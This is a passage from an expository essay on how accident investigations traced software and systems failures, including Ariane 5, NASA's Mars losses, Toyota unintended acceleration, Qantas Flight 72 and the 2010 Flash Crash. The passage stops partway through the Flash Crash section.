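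He imagined that the engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits of storage. The rocket would have exploded in the same way, but he wrote that the board would have reported a hardware design error. Proving every module correct against its specification would not have prevented the explosion either, because the fault was an omission in the specification.

Le Lann also objected to the board's remark that the rocket had "considerable redundancy". To survive f failures, a system needs f + 1 units if failed units go silent, because one will still be working. If failed units may send wrong data, the good units have to outvote them, which takes at least 2f + 1 units in total. Ariane had two units, enough to survive one silent failure, but the active unit sent diagnostic bits after it failed. Le Lann concedes that more units would not have saved this flight, since they would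 all have run the same software.

He counted ten faults and attributed them to the lack of a rigorous method of systems engineering, such as the proof-based method his research group was developing. Leveson's warning about investigators who stop at a cause with a known remedy applies to him too. He was also somewhat unfair to the board, which had reported the missing trajectory and the missing system test. Its formal conclusion, however, mentioned only the software and inadequate analysis and testing.

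In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann reduced the ten faults to a single cause, the failure to specify that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. The next two flights succeeded with the alignment function switched off, so corrections to its code could not explain their success, but switching it off was the board's own first recommendation. A single cause is also hard to accept, since the rocket might well have survived if the units had kept sending estimates.

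Le Lann's argument matters most for what an organisation does next. If it believes it has a software problem, it will probably inspect its code, but reviewers who haven't seen Ariane 5's trajectory could study the BH conversion closely and find nothing wrong with it.

### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the accident a "reuse specification error". In their method, each piece of a program states what it requires of its inputs, called a precondition, and what it guarantees about its results, called a postcondition. The conversion would have carried a precondition such as

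horizontal bias ≤ maximum bias

in the code itself, where anyone who wanted to reuse it would see it. On Ariane, they complained, the limit appeared only in an obscure part of a document. They thought that a contract would probably have prevented the loss, because testers could have turned on automatic checks and reviewers would have compared every use of the routine with its precondition. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts, and the article recommends it warmly.

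In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997), who worked on flight control systems at Lockheed, doubted every step needed for the contract to work. A programmer would have had to write a precondition against an event that the team considered improbable, and write it correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read the code, notice this precondition among many others, and compare it with a trajectory that the partners had deliberately left out of the specification.

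The example in the article is unconvincing because it takes an integer as input. The overflow happened when the program converted a floating-point number to an integer, so the error would have come before the check. The example also sets no lower limit, although any value below −32,768 would overflow too.

Leaving the precondition checks on during flight might not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and an exception is what shut down the units on Ariane 5. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves expected that limited computing capacity would have ruled out in-flight checks. Garlington instead proposed an integrated test of the whole system, which needed no new programming language and which the board had said was feasible.

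Meyer replied in an online discussion that the article had never claimed that only contracts could have found the flaw, which "would be silly". Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, took a middle position. He called the accident a requirements error, but thought Jézéquel and Meyer's reasoning was defective because they ruled out a design error and then proposed a change to the design.

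But he agreed with their basic point. If the language had forced programmers to write "no handler" beside the conversion, safety reviewers would at least have had the assumption in front of them, though he admitted they might still skim past it.

All of these critics worked from the board's account of events, and each found the missing safeguard in his own field. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024), a review of more than two dozen accidents, cites an earlier observation that a metallurgist tends to find metallurgical causes and a systems engineer finds faults in systems engineering. The critics' remedies for Ariane were more alike than their diagnoses, because each required somebody to state the range of BH and compare it with Ariane 5's expected trajectory, whether in a contract, a system specification or a test.

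### Mars Climate Orbiter: a missing factor of 4.45

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in late 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter was due to go into orbit on 23 September but flew too low and entered the atmosphere. According to Leveson, the investigation board said the "root" cause was the failure to use metric units in a ground software file. The file gave thruster data in English units, but the software that modelled the trajectory required metric ones.

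One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. If the thrusters pushed with 10 pounds of force and the model took 10 newtons as its input, that input was only 22% of the actual 44.5 newtons. The model therefore underestimated how far each firing pushed the spacecraft off its path.

The developers later explained how the error got in. They had reused software from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, in which the thruster equation correctly included the factor 4.45. Nobody had marked the factor with a clear comment, and it was not obvious in the equation. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so the programmers replaced the equation with the supplier's, which was in English units, and the factor was lost. The acceptance test did not reveal this because testers compared the file with a manual calculation with the same mistake.

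Leveson had to go outside the official report for this history. The report recommended training the programmers to follow the interface specification, which according to the developers did require metric units. A journalist, James Oberg, claimed that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had never specified the units. The recommended training makes sense only if the specification was clear about units and the programmers ignored it.

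The Mars board did ask about management. It criticised a widespread belief that orbiting Mars was routine after 30 years of successful navigation. It also found that navigators had reported discrepancies only informally. Formatting errors in the thruster files had kept navigators from using them for four months, and within a week of the repair there were signs that the numbers were too low. The board's chairman, Arthur Stephenson, told a press conference that an end-to-end test would have caught the error. The investigators covered the faulty file and the management failings, but said little about how the programmers came to write the file that way.

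### Mars Polar Lander: a cause without a record

Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Its software was supposed to turn off the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so they would not tip the lander over. A magnetic sensor on each of the three legs signalled contact with the ground. These sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface.

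Engineers knew about the false signals, but the software requirements did not specifically describe them, and the designers did not account for them. In the most likely scenario, the software began using the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, registered a false signal as a touchdown, and shut down the engines, causing the lander to fall to the surface at 22 metres per second.

Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. Johnson (2001), in *The Detection, Reduction and Mitigation of Failure in Safety-Critical Systems*, attributes the lack of telemetry to design decisions and a limited budget, and says that it made identifying a definitive root cause impossible. He also thinks that earlier software failures, including the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, helped draw the investigators' attention to software.

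The explanation is still better supported than AECL's microswitch theory about the Hamilton overdose, because false signals were normal for these sensors and the lander's software probably received one. But there is no evidence that the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres, and something else could have destroyed it earlier.

The official reports went beyond the code here too, blaming cost and schedule pressure and poor communication between teams. After engineers found wiring errors in a test of the lander, they did not repeat the tests that could have revealed the software flaw. According to Leveson, the reasons have not been disclosed.

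### Leveson's comparison of five losses

Leveson compared the official reports on Ariane 5, the two Mars spacecraft, the Milstar satellite and SOHO, a European and American solar observatory that lost contact with Earth in June 1998. She looked for what she calls systemic factors, the reasons people made the technical errors and failed to catch them. She sorted these into safety culture, management and technical practice, and used outside accounts when an official report contained too little information.

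She found that several of the reports implicated the software but "never investigated the software development process in any depth". Some even described the software process as adequate when the evidence showed it was not. The Milstar report is the main exception, since its board blamed the whole development and testing process.

That investigation found that the filter with the mistyped constant was unnecessary. The spacecraft's maker had determined this earlier but kept the filter for "consistency", much as the Ariane engineers had kept the alignment function for commonality. The group responsible for independently checking the software had used default constants instead of the flight constants. Shortly before launch, an engineer noticed that the rocket's measured roll rate was wrong and left a voicemail for the company's engineers in Denver, who never spoke to her directly.

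At SOHO, the flight team had shortened its procedures to save money and reduce wear on the gyroscopes. The person who changed one set of commands did not know that a software function had to be switched back on each time a particular gyroscope was stopped, although the team had received this information by email. Three months before controllers lost contact with the spacecraft, software problems had put it into an emergency mode. Someone had recommended a full review of software and procedures, but the team gave other tasks priority. Controllers regained contact after four months.

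Unneeded software turns up in all five cases except Mars Climate Orbiter. Software running at the wrong time also turns up, as on the Mars lander, whose designers had started the touchdown program early to avoid sudden peaks in the computer's workload. In every case, one group of engineers lacked information that another group had.

Leveson found these similarities in cases she chose because software had played a part, and she did not compare those cases with successful missions, which may also have confusing email and leftover code. Her finding about the reports is more secure, because anyone can check whether a report explains how an error got into the software. She suggests putting more software experts on investigation boards.

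### Why the usual safety analyses miss design errors

After the loss of Mars Polar Lander, JPL's review board recommended fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, and redundancy where appropriate. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure would affect the system. Leveson thinks these methods are poorly suited to software because engineers developed them for hardware that wears out at random, whereas software errors are all design errors.

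The hazard analysis that JPL produced after the loss listed specific dangers for each phase of the descent, such as a ruptured propellant line or too much sideways speed at touchdown. For software, it gave the same single entry for every phase: "Flight software fails to execute properly". But in the suspected accident the software did execute. In her view, a useful entry would describe the dangerous behaviour, such as software shutting down the descent engines too soon. Designers could then ask what might cause it and add a check.

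Redundancy can fail as it did with Ariane's two identical units, and it can also introduce new faults. Leveson cites a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, and the control software worked perfectly.

Leveson may be too hard on fault trees. A tree that started from "engines shut down too soon" could include a false signal from a leg, if someone who knew about the sensors helped to draw it. The method can cover software behaviour, but it doesn't help engineers identify which behaviour to worry about. She does want analysts to extend existing techniques to software, develop new ones, and use them before anyone writes the code. She approved of the Mars Climate Orbiter board's call for a programme to identify hazards throughout a mission.

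### Requirements as the new universal cause

Leveson argues that almost all software accidents in aerospace come from flawed requirements, meaning a misunderstanding about what the software should do. Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that testers found on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft offers some support. The errors that affected safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Ladkin wrote that over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors, citing a JPL study that he said had "become folklore".

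Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, warn against blaming every accident on requirements. Investigators can always say after an accident that the requirements should have ruled it out. They may then reason that the requirements process must have failed, because otherwise the engineers would have known about the problem and fixed it, but that reasoning would apply to almost any accident.

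The statistics also depend heavily on how people sort the errors. One study of more than 1,000 bug reports attributed 24% to requirements, and another of more than 16,000 attributed only 8%. Johnson and Holloway doubt that the teams in the second study were so much better at writing requirements. The first study used nine broad categories, while the second used several dozen narrower ones.

Their own example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine near Launceston, Tasmania, in October 2002. About three and a half minutes after the pilots applied full power for take-off, the engine's electronic controller cut off the fuel. Both of the controller's channels had failed. In one, stray changes to unused memory had caused a self-check to fail. The manufacturer changed the pattern that filled this memory. An analyst could easily call the original pattern a requirements error, because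 nobody had asked for a design that tolerated stray changes.

The other channel had failed because solder joints had cracked at five resistors, probably from repeated heating and cooling. Both channels used the same type of resistor, so both were vulnerable. The controller could also record intermittent faults without warning the maintenance staff. An investigator who stopped at the memory pattern would have missed these problems. About three weeks after the first failure, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, and inspectors found cracked joints in both channels of that engine's controller. The crew landed safely both times.

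Johnson and Holloway do not deny that requirements matter, and the Ariane trajectory is a very clear case of a missing one. But an inquiry that stops at the specification instead of the code can still stop too soon. Calling the accident a requirements failure doesn't explain why the partners agreed to leave the trajectory out.

They also note that few accident reports make recommendations about how engineers develop software. Investigators may be missing a chance to prevent similar faults in later products, or they may have reasonably decided that nobody can write perfect requirements and that their first duty is to make the existing machines safe. The manufacturer and the airline did that for the 717 by changing the software, modifying the circuit boards and checking the fault logs more often. None of those measures addressed how the manufacturer would write the requirements for its next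 controller.

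## Toyota and Qantas Flight 72: looking for a fault that left no trace

The Mars Polar Lander investigators had nothing to examine. In two later cases, investigators had the machines, the software and the manufacturers' help, but could not reproduce the suspected fault. In 2010, American engineers spent ten months looking for an electronic cause of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. Australia's ATSB spent three years investigating a Qantas airliner that had twice pitched nose-down without a pilot command. Neither team found what had triggered the events, but the ATSB could explain why the aircraft had reacted so violently.

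### A throttle worked by software

An engine's throttle is a valve that lets in air, and more air means more power. In older cars a mechanical linkage connected the throttle to the accelerator pedal. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced that linkage with sensors, a motor and a computer called the engine control module, according to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

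Two sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal. The main processor calculates how far the throttle should open and drives the motor that moves it, while a second processor checks the first and can cut the motor's power. If one pedal sensor fails, the car switches to a "limp home" mode that normally opens the throttle no more than about 15 degrees beyond idle. If either sensor shows that the driver has released the pedal, the computer cuts off the fuel whenever the engine exceeds 2,500 revolutions per minute. When the system detects a fault, it usually stores a diagnostic trouble code for a mechanic to read.

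The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, received 426,911 complaints from owners of all makes of car between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. More than half of the reported events involved a wide-open throttle with no known cause. Many drivers also said the brakes had not worked, but mechanics typically found no fault in the throttle or the brakes.

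Some incidents had a mechanical explanation. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and certain pedals stuck. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for these two defects. At hearings in February 2010, members of Congress asked whether the electronics could also be to blame, and NHTSA asked NASA to find out.

### What NASA could examine

NASA had to determine whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether these could realistically occur in ordinary use. The engineers presumed that a flaw existed and looked for it. They concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose software had more than 280,000 lines of code. They studied the code in California from mid-April to mid-August 2010, with an interpreter for meetings with Toyota's engineers.

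The engineers used automated tools to scan the code for common errors, and a program called a model checker to explore how its tasks could interact. They also built mathematical models of the throttle control and checked them against real cars. NHTSA supplied six Camrys bought from owners who had complained. The engineers exposed these cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in a typical certification test. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

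In its study, NASA did not evaluate Toyota's procedures for managing hazards, left out faults that depended on narrow timing margins, and could not watch what happened inside the control module's hardware. It also relied on Toyota for facts that its tools could not establish. To calculate how long one piece of code could take to run, for example, NASA's engineers needed to know how many times a loop might repeat. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to NASA's report, states that they entered the limit Toyota's engineers gave them, which was 20. Because the processor's exact design was a trade secret, they based the calculation on a similar processor.

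### When missing evidence counts

NASA found no Toyota that would repeatedly open its throttle wide by itself. It identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could do this without leaving a trouble code. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together imitate a driver pressing the accelerator. In the other, the main processor's software would open the throttle but otherwise keep running the engine normally, so the second processor would not detect the fault.

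The engineers found some physical evidence for the first. In a pedal from a complainant's car, a tin whisker, a thin crystal of metal, had grown between the two sensor outputs and partly connected them. This could make the throttle hesitate and then jump by up to 15 degrees, although it closed again when the driver released the pedal. A wide-open throttle without the driver's foot on the pedal would have required a second fault, with the right resistance and in the right order.

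NASA thought this unlikely because most such faults would fall outside the narrow range that escaped detection. They would leave trouble codes, and warranty records showed no sign of enough codes. The reasoning is sound, and a simple formula shows when it works:

odds of a fault after the search = odds before × P(no trace | fault) ÷ P(no trace | no fault).

P(no trace | fault) is the probability of finding no trace if the fault exists. Suppose the fault would leave a trace nine times in ten, and a car without the fault never shows one. Finding no trace then cuts the odds that the fault exists to a tenth. But if the fault never leaves a trace, finding none does not change the odds.

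A software malfunction could easily leave no trace. NASA noted that neither the car nor the diagnostic equipment recorded what the software had been doing before an incident. Road testing was also unlikely to reveal a fault. Toyota reported 35 million miles of testing, but owners reported unintended acceleration only about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused every reported incident, Toyota could have expected only 35 ÷ 1,400 = 0.025 incidents in its tests.

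NASA wrote in its report that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur" and "does not vindicate the system". It also concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the wide throttle openings that owners had described.

### "The verdict is in"

Officials sounded more certain than NASA. In an announcement first issued on 8 February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). He added "Period" at the news conference, according to The Fiscal Times' *No Electronic Flaws in Toyotas That Would Cause Acceleration* (2011). The newspaper called the result "a measure of long-awaited vindication" for Toyota, although NASA had expressly declined to vindicate the throttle system.

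The announcement also claimed that NASA had found no electronic flaws "capable of" producing large throttle openings. But NASA had described a pair of faults that could produce them, and doubted only that the pair occurred in real cars.

NHTSA also dropped one of NASA's qualifications. NASA had written that it found no software defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration "with the tools utilized" in the study. In its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), NHTSA wrote that NASA "found no flaws in the software code" that would cause unintended acceleration. NHTSA then concluded that the system had no flaws that could reasonably be expected to cause the incidents.

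NHTSA had some reason to be firmer. A regulator must decide whether to demand a recall, and it cannot wait for proof that a system has no faults, which NASA said no reasonable amount of testing could provide. NHTSA also planned research into the reliability of car electronics, and said it would consider rules on crash recorders and on brakes that override the accelerator. But its announcement did not explain how much the search had left unresolved.

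### The wrong pedal

NHTSA had positive evidence for another explanation, that drivers had pressed the accelerator believing it was the brake. Most complaints described a car that surged from a standstill or a very low speed, often while the driver was reportedly braking. For a fault to explain such an incident, the throttle would have to open at the same moment that the brakes seemed useless. NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes, but a driver who presses the wrong pedal experiences both effects.

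Between March and August 2010, NHTSA staff inspected 58 vehicles after alleged incidents, using data from their event data recorders, which store readings from around the time of a crash. Six vehicles had no usable data, and 12 of the incidents turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. One of the remaining 40 involved a trapped pedal. In the other 39, the records indicated that the driver had pressed the accelerator and had not braked, or had braked only in the last second or so. NHTSA had tested the recorders on a track against independent instruments.

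The timing of complaints also suggested that the electronics were not the cause. NASA found no consistent increase in complaints when Toyota introduced the new throttle, but did find one when the subject was in the news. NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents by the end of 2010, 64 of them after a widely reported floor-mat recall in October 2009.

This is strong evidence that many drivers pressed the wrong pedal, but not that all of them did. NHTSA attributed the few long, high-speed incidents mostly to floor mats and did not think pedal errors explained them. NASA considered pedal errors an established cause but could not estimate how common they were. The evidence also came from cars other than the 2005 Camry, whose software NASA had studied most closely, because that car's recorder did not store data from before a crash.

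The National Academies called the report NHTSA's most comprehensive on the subject in more than 20 years. The software was examined again in court.

### What Barr found in the code

A 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. The resulting lawsuit, Bookout v. Toyota, went to trial in 2013. The plaintiffs' software expert was Michael Barr, an engineer specialising in embedded systems, the computers inside machines. He and three colleagues had studied Toyota's code over about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland.

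In his slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argued that NASA had worked from incorrect information. The table shows the main differences.

| | NASA's understanding | Barr's account |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the main processor's memory | The hardware detected and corrected them | The memory had no such protection |
| Backup copies of critical variables | The program kept several copies of its throttle variables | It kept no backup of the target throttle angle or of key operating-system data |
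| Stack use | 1,688 of 4,096 bytes, or 41% (Toyota's figure) | 94%, not counting recursion |

Memory protection matters because a stray particle, an electrical disturbance or a software error can change a single bit. NASA had considered particle strikes and thought the car well defended, partly because it believed that the memory corrected its own errors and that the program kept copies of critical variables. According to Barr, somebody had told NASA that the memory had error correction, but it had none, and the program did not copy all of the critical variables. NASA could presumably have checked for error correction by testing one chip.

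The stack is the memory in which a program keeps track of unfinished work. If the stack overflows, the program overwrites the memory next to it. Barr calculated that the Camry's stack could fill to 94%, leaving about 250 of its 4,096 bytes free. He thought Toyota had overlooked about 350 functions and the memory the operating system needed to switch between tasks.

NASA had already seen part of this weakness. Toyota's tool for measuring the stack could not handle recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and uses more of the stack each time. Toyota had allowed more than twice the calculated size as a margin, and said that recursion could happen no more than once on any path. NASA's engineers traced one function and found that recursion happened twice, which Toyota's engineers confirmed. NASA did not analyse the other recursive functions.

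Barr also examined the code of the second processor, which was supposed to catch the first one's errors. NASA described its access to the design and source code as unrestricted, but according to Barr it never received the second processor's code. A Toyota engineer testified that the company had not received that code either and had not reviewed the processor's design.

### Killing a task

The Camry's computer, like the Therac-25's, ran several tasks at once, 24 in all. Barr argued that one changed bit in the operating system's data could stop a task while the others kept running. The most dangerous task to lose was the one he called Task X, which calculated the throttle command from the pedal's position. If Task X stopped, the separate task that drove the throttle motor would keep following the last command it had received.

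Task X also ran all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described, as well as the code that set most of the trouble codes. If Task X stopped, the throttle could therefore stick open, and the software that should have responded would have stopped too.

Tests on real cars confirmed that this could happen. In one, the cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour when the task died. The car accelerated for 30 seconds and passed 90, and no fail-safe intervened. In another, at about 45 miles per hour, the driver was already touching the brake when the task died. The fail-safe acted only after the driver took his foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

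The Camry had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless the software regularly signals that it is running. But a routine driven by the clock sent these signals, and it kept sending them when most of the other tasks had died. Barr's results list 15 of the 24 tasks as having died undetected in at least one vehicle test. Each of the 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, so nobody could test them all.

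These tests undermine two of NASA's assumptions. NASA thought that a corrupted value would have to persist to cause a long acceleration, and that it could not easily persist because the program refreshed most of its data at least every 16 milliseconds. But a task that has died no longer refreshes its data. NASA also considered it highly likely that a malfunction caused by recursion would restart the computer, but in Barr's tests the computer often kept running after tasks died.

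### What the tests did not show about the crash

Barr's tests showed what the car would do if a task died, but not that one had died in Bookout's car. The switch failure that AECL wired into the Therac-25 after the Hamilton overdose had the same limit. Barr's slides listed several kinds of defect that could corrupt memory, but did not trace any incident on the road to corruption from one of them.

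Barr admitted that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. He said that restarting the car had erased the evidence and that Toyota should have made the software log its errors. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped running without being detected. He relied on another expert's opinion that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed, and on testimony that the driver was alert and braking. Photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal, and inspectors had found no mechanical problem.

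This argument by elimination depends on having properly ruled out the alternatives. The evidence of braking counts against the explanation NHTSA favoured for most other incidents. But Barr was an expert for one side, and Toyota disputed his conclusions. One of its engineers testified that all software has bugs, and that the question was whether a particular bug was important.

The jury found Toyota liable, but its verdict does not tell engineers which line of code failed, or whether one did.

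It is also hard to say how much NASA should have found. Barr's team had more than four times as long with the code, and it had the second processor's program. If somebody gave NASA wrong information about the memory, that person or company is largely responsible for what NASA missed. But NASA had the main processor's code and could have asked what would happen if a task died, even if it hadn't found anything that would kill one. The ATSB asked a similar question about an Airbus.

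### Two dives over the Indian Ocean

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Three air data inertial reference units measured the aircraft's speed, altitude and movement. They also supplied the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers can push the nose down to prevent a stall.

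The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) found that the command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft descended 650 feet.

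Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and lost about 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots feared another pitch-down and diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

The flight control computers had received correct angles from the other two units throughout. They normally compared all three values and used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the others, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a value from memory. This method handled a single spike very well. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the remembered value, the computers could accept the spike as real.

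As a simplified example, suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the first unit's reading spikes to 50. The average of the first two units is then (50 + 2) ÷ 2 = 26 degrees. The computers would respond as if the aircraft were about to stall, although two of the three units showed a normal angle.

### The search for a trigger

The ATSB concluded that the spikes probably arose because the faulty unit's processor sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. An altitude, for example, could go out labelled as an angle of attack. The other computers could not detect the error from the label.

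The bureau could not determine exactly why the processor had started doing this "despite extensive testing and analysis", according to a statement quoted by FlightGlobal. Its investigators found several kinds of evidence that the cause was unlikely to be a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration, or electromagnetic interference from inside or outside the aircraft, including from a naval communication station near Learmonth. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

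The air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) worked normally after a restart. Investigators knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation. Two, in 2006 and 2008, involved the same unit on the same aircraft, and the third involved another Qantas A330 in December 2008. This made it likely that a few units had a slight hardware weakness, and the ATSB suggested that a rare event had triggered the failures. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, examined many possible mechanisms but could not identify the right one, according to the ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure*.

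### Why the aircraft was vulnerable

The ATSB could explain the dives without identifying the trigger. The flight recorder had captured the spikes, and investigators could see from the algorithm how spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get through. The bureau named the algorithm's weakness and the unit's failure together as the causes of the accident.

The bureau then asked why nobody had found the weakness earlier. Airbus had developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, with peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary that quotes the bureau's report, a redesign had accidentally introduced the weakness into the algorithm. The safety assessment had identified that a false high angle of attack could make the aircraft pitch down, but not the sequence of spikes that made it do so on this flight. The unit's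 built-in tests could not detect the problem either, because nobody had designed them to look for it.

The algorithm had met the certification requirements. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the rules allowed for an event classed as "hazardous". An inquiry that looked only for a breach of the rules could have stopped there, but the ATSB called for research into how engineers and safety analysts evaluate complex designs, and how better tools and training could help them.

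The manufacturers' remedies depended on what the investigators could explain. Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for switching off a faulty unit and then redesigned the algorithm, which the ATSB accepted in *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. Northrop Grumman could not remove a fault whose mechanism it did not know, so it improved the unit's ability to detect the fault. It also calculated that the unit still met its safety targets when particle strikes were included. The ATSB pointed out in *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) susceptibility to single event effects* that this analysis did not make existing units less susceptible.

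### The question NHTSA did not ask

The ATSB had some advantages over NASA. It was investigating one flight and had a recorder that had captured the false data and a unit that engineers could take apart. NASA had thousands of complaints, many of them probably about drivers' mistakes, and no car in which it could reproduce the problem at will. The ATSB also depended on the manufacturers, since Airbus and Northrop Grumman both took part in its investigation, but it could check what they said against the recorded data.

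The two inquiries also had different questions to answer. NHTSA wanted to know whether an electronic fault had caused the incidents. When NASA found no evidence of one, officials could announce that finding as a verdict. The ATSB asked what had caused the spikes, and also why the aircraft had responded to bad data from one unit when the other two were working. It could answer the second question without answering the first.

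NASA studied the Camry's defences in detail and found many, but it looked mainly for a complete path from a plausible fault to an open throttle. It had no remit to evaluate how Toyota managed hazards during design. An inquiry into the car's tolerance of faults could have started from a dead task or a corrupted throttle command and asked what would stop the car from accelerating. Barr proposed a check in which the second processor would restart the main one if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the chip already had the necessary inputs and enough memory, so the check would have added nothing to the cost of each car.

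NASA noted that in limp-home mode the throttle closed when the driver braked, and that such an override protects against electronic, software and mechanical failures. Toyota had already added one to some newer Camrys as part of the floor-mat recall. The override is useful even if nobody knows why the throttle opened, provided it does not run in the same software task that failed.

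## The 2010 Flash Crash: many programs and no faulty one

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, though no news could explain either movement. The investigators of the Flash Crash had to examine a whole market, whereas NASA and the ATSB each had a particular machine to examine and a manufacturer who could explain it. Thousands of people and programs were trading for competing parties, and nobody has shown that any of the programs malfunctioned.

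Two regulators investigated together. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares.

### Futures, market makers and fast traders

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades only on CME Group's Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and in May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect shares they own against a fall.

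Orders wait in an electronic order book until somebody accepts their price. Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from people in a hurry to sell and hope to resell soon at a small profit. High-frequency traders use very fast programs that buy and sell all day but never hold many contracts for long. Neither group was obliged to keep trading the E-mini, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash*, a study of every account that traded it that day.

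Other programs carry out arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference between two prices for the same thing. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, an arbitrage program buys the E-mini and sells the shares, or sells a fund that holds them. This normally keeps prices in the two markets close together. It also couples the markets tightly, in Perrow's sense, because heavy selling in Chicago leads to selling in New York within milliseconds.

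### From 2:32 to 3:08

Prices had been falling for much of the day, amid worry about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) identify it as Waddell & Reed in another paper called *The Flash Crash*.

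The E-mini began to fall steeply at about 2:42 and lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, the order book contained buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Shares were slower to recover. Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chair, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 573 points in five minutes, to 9,872.57 at 2:47. That was 9.16% below the previous day's close, not quite enough to halt trading across the whole market. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

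These prices came from "stub quotes", offers that market makers had posted so far from the real price that they expected nobody to accept them. When the serious offers disappeared, incoming orders matched the stubs. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. According to the SEC, more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, briefly lost over half their value. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

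### Selling 9% of the volume

The mutual fund company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", in the regulators' words. A busy market can usually absorb more selling, so this rule looks prudent. But volume can also rise because fast traders are passing the same contracts among themselves, without any new buyer who wants to keep them.

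Suppose everybody else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. In its first minute the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. But if each of the 900 changes hands six times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, they add 5,400 to the volume. The program then sells 9% of 15,400, or 1,386.

| | Contracts sold if buyers keep them | Contracts sold if each changes hands six times |
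|---|---|---|
| First minute | 900 | 900 |
| Second minute | 981 | 1,386 |
| Third minute | 988 | 1,648 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 |

If each contract changes hands *h* times, the program's sales settle at

S = 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09*h*).

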